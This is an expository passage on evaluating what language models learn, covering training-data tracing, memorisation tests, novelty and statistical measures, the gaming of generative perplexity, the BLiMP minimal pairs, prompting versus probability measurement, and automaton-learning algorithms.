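Current training texts are more than ten times as long as the Pile, but a good index makes them quick to search. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes it. The index lists every position in 4.6 trillion tokens, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a piece of generated text, a program finds where that piece would belong in the list and checks the two neighbouring entries. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

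When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a search of the indexed training text found documents with exactly those words, so the model had a chance to learn the sentence. The match doesn't show that any of these documents caused the answer, because the model might have given the same answer after training without them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes or citations.

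In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used the same kind of search on 200,000 outputs from three base models, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. They varied the models' input and counted the outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training text, across four pairings of a model with a training corpus.

| Input | Outputs with a copied run of at least 50 tokens |
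|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence close to the training subjects | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3. Barmina and colleagues examined 100 of its matches, starting with the longest, and 72 were code or coding exercises. Other models produced licences and web-page templates. Samples generated without a prompt may contain the most copying, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to see what a model has learned. The temperature of 0.7 probably raised the rates, since lower temperatures raised Pythia's.

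Even when an output began with text from a training document, most of the text it copied came from other documents. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of these outputs correctly reproduced the next 50 tokens of the original document, so a researcher who checked only that document would have missed most of the copying.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model can reproduce a short passage from its training text without having memorised it, because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next ten tokens exactly. The output matched for 7.5% of passages from the training text and about 1.8% of passages that were not in it, so predictability explains about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates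 were 0.74% and 0.02%, so the longer test produces few false positives.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. They compute the probability the model gives to a passage after its natural opening, then do the same for N control passages of the same kind that weren't in the training text. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage being tested, p is 0.005. A researcher who claims memorisation only when p is 0.01 or less will make that claim for at most 1% of unseen passages, provided the controls are comparable.

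For a single book, the control is a similar book from outside the training text. With Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for 50-token passages ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The lower figure corresponds to an average probability of about 0.29 per token. A passage whose probability is slightly above that threshold would practically never appear in a sample, even though the model gives it more probability than its predictability explains. Samples alone can therefore miss a great deal of memorised text. A passage that fails the test may also be memorised in some way that this prompt doesn't bring out.

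### Paraphrases and nonsense

Exact matching misses paraphrases. If a model changes one word in every five of a memorised article, its five-word sequences can all be new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. They define the semantic novelty of a generated text y as

min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

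where C is the training corpus, φ turns a text into an embedding, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way. In practice they retrieved the 100 nearest training passages, compared them with the generated text in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, and divided each similarity score by the median score for human text. A result of 1 means that the text is as close to the training corpus as human text is, and a higher result means that it is closer.

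They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After 1,000 tokens of human text, SmolLM's continuations scored about 1 and SmolLM2's slightly higher. Without that text, both families generated passages closer to the training corpus, especially in short chunks. This agrees with Barmina and colleagues, who found exact matches in unprompted text.

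Davydov and colleagues also report that training a model as an assistant makes its correct answers more novel, but their own example raises doubts. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88. The assistant warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, where a lower score means a more novel answer. The benchmark's reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the assistant's answer is at best misleading. Short, plain statements may also closely match training text because there are few ways to word them.

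Novel wording can also be nonsense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers rated expressions in stories by people and models. To count as creative, an expression had to be original and make sense both alone and in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of the ratings did not meet that standard. In the stories by two OLMo models, the more novel expressions were also less likely to fit their context. New text is evidence of generalisation only if it's also right, which is why it was useful to check GPT-2's invented words by hand.

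### Statistical profiles

Some comparisons use overall counts instead of searching for passages. The best known uses Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), with s close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one.

Human text is a better standard for generated text than Zipf's law. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) compares a million texts from each of several models with held-out Wikipedia text. The worst-looking text came from a simple model of three-word sequences that sampled only from the most likely next words. This text fitted Zipf's law best, at a distance of 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.148 for Wikipedia. But its word frequencies were the furthest from Wikipedia's, at a distance of 0.251, compared with 0.004 for a transformer's plain samples. Even random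 letters broken up by spaces produce a curve like Zipf's, according to *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025).

Text length and the share of function words such as "that" and "so" depend heavily on the sampler. With plain sampling, a recurrent network's distribution of text lengths was within 0.014 of Wikipedia's, but it was 0.516 away with the sampler that kept the most likely candidates. The transformers used too few new words as their texts grew longer, a sign of repetition.

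Text from more recent models still differs statistically from human text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds that, in nine datasets, model text has less variety in its rare words than human text. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that model text compresses more than human text of similar length, which means it contains more repeated patterns. These statistics can show that a model's text differs from human text, but a good match is weak evidence that the model has learned grammar. For example, shuffling all the words in a book destroys its grammar but doesn't change its word-frequency curve.

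### Generative perplexity

Another common score, generative perplexity, measures how predictable a generator's samples are to a second model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the second model gives each token based on the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers often use this score for diffusion language models, which start from noisy or blank text and revise many positions at once. The exact probability that such a model gives to a text is usually impractical to compute, so they use the second model's probabilities instead.

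In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) showed that samplers with no training can match trained models on this score. They built four such samplers from counts of common tokens and phrases, then used GPT-2 to score the 1,024-token texts the samplers produced. The table also gives unigram entropy, which researchers use to catch repetition by measuring word variety within a text, and MAUVE, which compares a whole collection of samples with human text.

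| Source | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Unigram entropy | MAUVE (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM, a trained diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| The 400 commonest tokens in order, over and over | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Random tokens, with the second half repeating the first | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
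| Random common five-token phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Random draws from the 64 commonest tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

The list of 400 tokens begins with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to", and it beats Plaid on both of the usual scores. GPT-2 can probably predict the list easily once it starts to repeat. If it predicts the repeats almost perfectly, the perplexity on the first pass could be about 2,000 and the overall score would still be 19.6.

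The mathematics explains why the score rewards this. For texts of L tokens from a generator G and a scoring model R,

ln(generative perplexity) = (H(G) + KL(G‖R)) / L

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's texts, which measures how varied they are, and KL(G‖R) measures how far their distribution is from that of the scoring model, R. A generator can improve its score by matching R more closely or just by producing less varied texts. A generator that always writes the single text most probable under R gets the best possible score. Unigram entropy doesn't detect this lack of variety because it is calculated within one text at a time, and the list of 400 tokens has high unigram entropy even if every generated text is a copy of it.

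MAUVE detected all four crude samplers, but it isn't reliable on its own. On a second corpus with shorter texts, LangFlow, a trained model, scored only 0.009. Franca and Tong recommend combining several distributional measures with checks on variety and pairwise judgments by a capable language model. Three of the four language models they tested as judges ranked every crude sampler below every trained model.

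### When the training text is closed

Most developers, including many who publish weights, keep their training text private. Researchers then can't calculate n-gram novelty exactly and have to use a substitute.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compared chatbots' answers to ordinary requests with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. The chatbots came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the generated text consisted of runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. Aerni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since the models may also have learned from newer pages and private sources, and passages copied from those would not be matched. The lower bound assumes that the developers trained the models on the web text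 that was searched.

The human baseline consisted of stories, explanations and film reviews posted after the models' training data ended. The typical human text contained no 50-character match. However, some film reviewers had plagiarised, which raised the average overlap for film reviews to over 7% and made those reviews a poor baseline.

Aerni and colleagues had the models write news articles about real events from before and after their training cutoff. Articles about the earlier events overlapped with web text almost twice as much, so stock phrases of journalism can't account for all of the overlap. If the model's token probabilities are available, the test by Cooper and colleagues can support a claim about a particular book, using one published after the cutoff as the control.

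Generalisation is harder to show when a model's training text isn't public. A web search can find a copy of a generated passage but can't rule one out, and the case of "becomed" shows how unreliable intuition is about what a large corpus contains. Researchers can instead test the model on material created after its training ended, or on random combinations too numerous for any corpus to include.

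## Testing one hypothesis with controlled prompts

A researcher can also start with one claim about what a model has learned and choose inputs that could disprove it, usually minimal pairs. The researcher may then compare probabilities, count samples or ask the model a direct question, and these measurements often disagree.

### Designing the test

A controlled test takes six steps:

1. State a hypothesis that could be false, such as "this model matches a verb to its subject, whatever nouns come between them".
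2. Build minimal pairs that differ only in the form of the verb.
3. List the shortcuts that would also give correct answers, and add pairs on which each shortcut fails.
4. Choose the measure: token probabilities, sampled text or answers to a question.
5. Repeat the test with other words and, if it uses a question, with other phrasings of the question.
6. Decide in advance which result would count against the hypothesis.

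Shortcuts are easy to miss. "The keys to the cabinet" rules out matching the verb to the nearest noun, but a model that simply prefers "are" would still pass. Varying both nouns gives four openings:

| Opening | Correct verb | Verb matching the nearest noun | Verb if the model always prefers "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | are |
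| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |

Each shortcut gets two of the four right, and "The key to the cabinets" is the only one that both get wrong. A model could still get all four right by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, so the test also needs openings like "Near the cabinets, the key", where the first noun isn't the subject. Researchers can write such sentences by hand, but Li generated some from templates and took others from psychologists' experiments with people.

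One reason to set the criterion in advance is statistical. A model that guesses gets at least 15 of 20 pairs right about 2% of the time. If a researcher tries 20 phrasings of a question and reports the best, the chance that at least one reaches 15 by luck is about a third, assuming the phrasings give independent results.

### Matching the meaning

A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

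P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where m is the message, g is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if not, and the sum covers all messages and both values of g. Suppose that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε. Under some further assumptions, a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical version s′ of the same message then have

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

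Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error.

If two sentences have different messages, the difference in how probable those messages are can outweigh the effect of a grammatical error. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". Suppose (with invented numbers) that the message about "he" has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the one about Cordelia has 10⁻¹², and an error divides a sentence's probability by 1,000. The ungrammatical sentence then has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, ten times that of the grammatical one. The proper comparison for the ungrammatical sentence is "He went to the store himself", which has the same message and is 1,000 times more probable.

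Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. But when the researchers compared randomly chosen grammatical and ungrammatical sentences instead, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after adjusting for length and word frequency. Critics such as Leivada and colleagues see this overlap in scores as evidence against the whole method, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. Hu and colleagues reply that their formula predicts the overlap.

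*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) supports the critics with a test of eight models on variants of 50 grammatical sentences. Some variants were grammatical but rarer. Rare wording also lowers a sentence's probability, so a low probability alone doesn't identify an error. This objection is good against judging single sentences by their probability, but weaker against comparing pairs with the same meaning and similarly common words.

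### BLiMP

The standard collection of such pairs for English is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 categories of grammar. In one pair, "Many girls insulted themselves" is acceptable and "Many girls insulted herself" is not. Another pair contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with the unacceptable "The truck has ever tipped over".

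Linguists write sentence templates, and a program fills them with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddity affects both sentences in a pair equally. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) criticise the templates for producing sentences with little variety in structure. If so, a thousand pairs from one template provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests would.

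To score a model, the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to the two whole sentences in each pair:

score = share of pairs with P(acceptable sentence) > P(unacceptable sentence)

The size of the difference doesn't matter. Guessing would score 50%. In 2019 GPT-2 scored 81.5%, a recurrent network 69.8%, and a simple model of five-word sequences 61.2%. Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored within two points of people on subject-verb agreement but 14 points lower than people on rules about forming questions, such as the one that makes "Which is John fixing bikes?" unacceptable.

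A whole-sentence score includes the words after the verb, which can change the result. Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.12 and "are" 0.10, so the wrong verb is more probable. If the next word, "numerous", has a probability of 0.001 after "is" and 0.005 after "are", the products are 0.00012 and 0.0005, and the model passes. Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with scoring only the critical word. The averages were similar, but some results for particular models and rules differed a good deal.

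The labels can be wrong too. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set, and the majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs. Human checks cost money, and native speakers of some languages are hard to recruit, so researchers may want to use language models instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this on English and Quebec French pairs with published human judgments. As the title indicates, the substitution makes the test easier, probably because the checking model rejects pairs that similar models also get wrong.

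### Three measures of one sentence

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.10. The remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens, such as "were" and "that". A pairwise test scores this as correct because "are" is more probable than "is", but among samples at temperature 1 that continue with either verb, a quarter would have the incorrect "is".

Asking the model directly may give a third answer. Suppose the researcher shows the model both sentences and asks which is better, 1 or 2. With the correct sentence first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.70 and "2" 0.30. With the order reversed, it gives "1" 0.55 and "2" 0.45, so its answer is now wrong. The model gives "1" the higher probability in both orders. Scoring each order separately gives one out of two. Some researchers instead multiply the probabilities of the two right answers (0.70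 × 0.45 = 0.315) and of the two wrong ones (0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165). The first product is larger, so the model counts as correct.

| Measure | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Correct | Does the model give the right verb more probability than the wrong one? |
| Share of samples | 75% correct | When the model writes one of these verbs, how often is it the right one? |
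| Direct question | Depends on the order and the scoring | Can the model pick out the better sentence when someone asks? |

### One verb or every verb

All three results concern only one verb. A model could have learned "keys … are" but make mistakes with less common verbs. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes systematic knowledge from likely behaviour. A model's knowledge is systematic if it prefers the correct form of any verb. Its likely behaviour is how often the verbs it produces are correct.

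They measure both with a long list of verbs L. For an opening c, let v⁺ be the correct form of a verb and v⁻ the incorrect form. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs in L for which P(v⁺ | c) > P(v⁻ | c). The model-weighted score is

Σ P(v⁺ | c) / Σ [P(v⁺ | c) + P(v⁻ | c)]

with both sums taken over L. To continue the example, suppose that the list contains only "be" and "exist", and that the model gives "exist" 0.01 and the incorrect "exists" 0.03. The equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model gets one verb right and one wrong. The model-weighted score is 0.31/0.44, or about 0.70. A test that used only "be" would give a perfect score.

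Newman and colleagues started from 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were each a single token, which left about 1,000 for each model. The table gives their results for sentences like the one about the keys, where a phrase such as "to the cabinet" comes before the verb.

| Model | Pairwise test with a few chosen verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
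| BERT, uncased | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Testing only a few chosen verbs made every model look more systematic than it was. The models' mistakes were concentrated among verbs they were unlikely to produce. In another kind of sentence, cased BERT got over 94% of verbs right among those making up the top 90% of its probability, but under 80% among the least likely ones.

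The hand-picked verbs could also make a model look worse. One of the three verbs in the original test was "to like", and in "The senators that the skater … are young", cased BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But the model's most likely verb was "to meet", and it gave the correct "meets" a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.048 for "meet".

These models are old and small by current standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the distinction between model-weighted and equally weighted scores applies to any model. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's writing needs the model-weighted score. The equally weighted score is for judging whether the model has learned a general rule.

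### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct questions with probability measurements on four tasks.

| Task | Material | Direct measurement | Question put to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the actual last word | Which word is most likely to come next? |
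| Choose between two last words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which word is more probable | Which of these two words is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | 735 grammatical minimal pairs, 390 of them from BLiMP | Which sentence in the pair is more probable | Is this a good sentence of English? |
| Choose between two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same comparison | Which of these two sentences is better? |

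The news items dated from March 2023, after the models' training, so the models couldn't have memorised the endings. Hu and Levy wrote three prompts for each task. One asked a simple question before the sentence, one began "You are a helpful writing assistant" and gave an instruction, and one put the question after the sentence. They measured the probability of the answer in each case, so a difference between the methods couldn't come from sampling.

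The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. For every model that did better than chance, asking about two sentences together worked better than asking about each separately.

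Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods favoured the same items. The correlation between the methods was lower when the task was less like predicting the next word, and when the prompt was less like the bare sentence. Two methods that produce similar scores may therefore be measuring different things.

Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance, a distinction linguists make for people. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models, arguing that extra time can help a tired person get a sentence right but doesn't help a language model. His argument holds for a single prediction, but many models now write out their reasoning before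 they answer, and Hu and Levy point out that doing so can correct errors.

The study used only prompts without worked examples, and it left out the chat models of the time because OpenAI didn't provide their token probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI also stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its remaining models.

### Larger and newer models

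Later studies found that the gap depends on the model's size. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea of task demands from research on children. A child may know something but fail a test of it because they misunderstand the question or can't keep all the information in mind. For a language model, the demands of a grammar question include interpreting the question and linking each sentence to "1" or "2".

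Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Direct measurement again did better overall, but its advantage on grammar and word prediction shrank as the models grew. It also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained. The probability OLMo 7B gave the correct last word levelled off early when they measured it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the model for the word.

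By 2025, the ordering had reversed for the largest models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 grammatical pairs, using eight prompts. Probabilities gave better results than questions below 70 billion parameters and worse results from 70 billion up.

The two methods still agreed only weakly on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If both methods were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only 86.5%. Song and colleagues conclude that models use different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than they use to write. They also found no sign that a model's answers reflect its own probabilities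 in particular.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested how 17 newer models handle stress in answers to questions. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

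Comparing probabilities beat chance for every model. For small models it also beat asking the model directly, but some larger models did much better when asked to choose between two sentences. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one of the two prompts that offered this choice. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time generally worked worst.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write bold or capitals without a reason, so both sentences in a pair are improbable, and this obscures the difference between them. When the model is asked to choose between the sentences, they are part of the question, so it doesn't have to produce them. To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell less when the model was asked to choose. The number of cases in which asking was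 significantly more accurate than comparing probabilities rose from five to twelve.

Pasternak suggests that probabilities test something like production, while questions test something like comprehension. That fits the weak agreement Song and colleagues found, and it means neither method is correct for every purpose.

### How much the wording matters

Rephrasing a question can change a score more than switching models does. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points higher with its best. In a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites differences of up to 76 points from formatting alone.

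Part of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score its answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains that comparing the probabilities of fixed answers can cause the same problem. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, "PARIS" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.30. "Lyon" is the most probable single answer, although the two spellings of Paris add up to 0.40.

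A few precautions reduce these effects. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) presents both sentences of a pair together, since models asked about one sentence tend to answer yes, and averages over different orders. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks both which of two things is larger and which is smaller. A model that picks the first option, or the more famous name, will then give contradictory answers. For grammar, the equivalent is to ask which sentence is worse. Reporting the range of scores across phrasings along with the average also helps.

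### What a model can produce but seldom does

A model may also be able to produce something on request that it almost never writes otherwise. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) searched the output of GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for stories and advice in which a problem goes away without an ordinary cause, for example through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence.

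Shigemura wrote ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of time, each with one version that asked for a short story and another that asked for practical advice. Shigemura ran these 20 prompts five times on each model. None of the 300 resulting texts contained a supernatural or unexplained solution (95% confidence interval for the rate: 0% to 1.2%). In 90 separate trials, Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions. GPT-5.2 produced them in 25 of 30 trials, Claude in 26 and Gemini in 24.

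These results show clearly that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the models left the subject out. They are weaker evidence for Shigemura's claim that the models suppress such solutions, perhaps because of their training as assistants. Listing miracles is a different task from ending a story with one, and human writers might also avoid such endings. The study didn't include a comparison with human stories or a base model, which would help to separate these explanations.

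The count of zero also depends on the judgment of Shigemura, who labelled all the texts alone and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions. The confidence interval doesn't cover other prompts, such as a request for a fairy tale, which might regularly lead to miracles.

### Interpreting failure and success

A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks some knowledge when models that have the knowledge often fail too. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has or hasn't learned a rule. If models that know the rule fail a difficult question 80% of the time, and models that don't know it fail 98% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that this model knows the rule only from 50% to 45%. If models that know the rule instead fail just 5% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%.

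A researcher can learn more from a model's failure by reducing the task demands and adding an easy control. If the model can't choose between "The key is" and "The key are" in the same question format, its failure on harder sentences is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the agreement rule. The evidence is much stronger if the model passes the control but fails the harder pairs in every phrasing, and its token probabilities also favour the wrong verb.

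Passing a test is weak evidence that a model has some knowledge if it could pass without that knowledge. If models that rely on a shortcut pass 90% of the time and models that know the rule pass 95% of the time, a pass raises a 50% chance that a model knows the rule to only 51%. Pasternak checked for this by removing the context that determines which word to stress. Larger models still did slightly better than chance, so the pairs themselves contained some clues, but scores were much higher with the context.

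Four of the sets in BLiMP test when a clause can have a missing part, or gap, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" stands for the thing found. The 2019 models mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a gap that it needed, but failed when it had a gap that it shouldn't have. Anyone who had run only the first kind of test would have concluded that the models had learned the rule.

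## Reconstructing a grammar or a map from a model's continuations

A minimal pair tests a rule the researcher already has in mind. Researchers have also tried to recover a whole set of rules, such as a small grammar or a city's street plan, by comparing what a model produces after many openings.

### Histories with the same future

The comparison rests on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. It concerns finite automata, machines with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them as symbols arrive. To check agreement, such a machine only has to keep track of what affects which continuations are grammatical. Exactly the same continuations are grammatical after "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", so one state can stand for both. "The keys to the cabinet" needs a different state because it is the only one of the three that "are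 on the table" can follow.

More exactly, two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent in a language L if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is in L if and only if s₂x is in L

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise L only if this relation sorts all histories into finitely many groups. The smallest such automaton has one state per group, so any two of its states differ in at least one continuation, though that continuation may be long.

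Nested brackets don't meet the condition. "(((" needs three closing brackets and "((((" needs four, so each depth needs its own state, and the depth has no limit. Relative clauses nested in the middle of a sentence pose a similar problem. Each noun whose verb hasn't appeared yet may be singular or plural, so a machine needs 2^k states to track k such nouns. Handling one to three nouns takes 14 states in total, and handling one to ten takes 2,046.

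In *Understanding NLP Neural Networks by the Texts They Generate*, Pomarlan and Bateman (2018) studied a recurrent network that had learned noun-verb agreement from a simple grammar, in which relative clauses could come between the noun and its verb. They extracted a finite-state machine from the network to see what grammar it had learned. They expected the machines for realistic networks to be large, so they also grouped states and paths to get a smaller model that a person could follow. Without some step like this, the extracted machine may be as hard to understand as the network.

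States are also harder to define for language models, which usually give every token at least a tiny probability and so rule nothing out completely. Researchers have to decide how similar the probabilities after two histories must be for the histories to share a state, and a stricter standard produces more states.

### Merging states from samples

Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, proposed algorithms that use samples to recover the structure of the smallest probabilistic automaton that could have generated them. A probabilistic automaton has, for each state, a probability for each next symbol and for stopping. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Alergia, which they had published in 1994. It starts with far too many states and merges them:

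1. Arrange the samples in a tree with one node for each prefix, so that samples with the same beginning share a path.
2. At each node, count the samples that pass through it, those that continue with each symbol and those that stop.
3. Compare two nodes. If the share of samples continuing with some symbol differs by more than a set bound, keep the nodes apart.
4. Otherwise, make the same comparison for the nodes that each shared symbol leads to, and so on down the tree.
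5. If they all agree, merge the two nodes and add up their counts. Merge the nodes below them too, so that each symbol still leads to only one state.
6. Continue until no more merges are possible.

Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, give the test for step 3. It keeps two nodes apart if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples passing through the two nodes, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers that continue with the symbol in question, and α is an error setting. With 400 samples at each node and α at 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.358 × (1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.136.

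Suppose a researcher draws 400 continuations from a model after each of three openings, all of them starting with a verb, and gets these invented results:

| Opening | Continuations with a singular verb | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 384 | 0.96 |
| The key to the cabinets | 372 | 0.93 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 16 | 0.04 |

The first two shares differ by 0.03, which is within the bound, so the program merges these openings if the nodes below them are also similar enough. The merged state has a share of 756/800, or 0.945. The first and third shares differ by 0.92, so the program keeps those openings separate. The automaton now has one state for singular subjects and one for plural subjects, although no one gave the program any information about grammatical number.

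Baumgartner and Verwer note that the chance of wrongly separating two nodes with the same distribution can be as high as 2α, so an α of 0.05 allows a 10% chance, not 5%. α also doesn't limit the chance of wrongly merging two nodes that differ. If "cabinets" misleads the model slightly more often than "cabinet", the merge hides the difference. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take more than 8,000 samples per opening. With seven samples at each node, the bound is above 1, so the test can't separate any two nodes. Counts are often this low in the deepest parts of a tree, which can make a messy model look as if it had a simple grammar. With a language model, the researcher can at least put a rare prefix in the prompt and draw as many continuations as needed.

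Comparing many nodes causes the opposite mistake. *FlexFringe* (2022), which describes a software library for learning automata, explains that one merge may involve hundreds of tests. A few will probably fail by chance, which blocks the merge and leaves the automaton too large. If each test had a 1% chance of failing this way and the tests were independent, a merge that needed 100 of them would fail 63% of the time. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), on another library, adds that some versions of the procedure compare nodes with states that already include their samples, so the samples are not independent, although the test assumes they are. In practice, α mostly controls how readily states merge, and it is worth checking whether a reconstructed grammar stays the same when α changes.

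Baumgartner and Verwer's algorithm processes samples as they arrive, which suits language models because they can generate any number of samples. It merges states early and undoes a merge if later samples contradict it. On a standard set of test problems, it did slightly worse than Alergia did with all the data loaded at once.

### Learning from chosen strings

Samples mostly contain what a model is likely to write, so they may miss a rare continuation that separates two states. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, avoids this problem by choosing which strings to test. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string it gets wrong.

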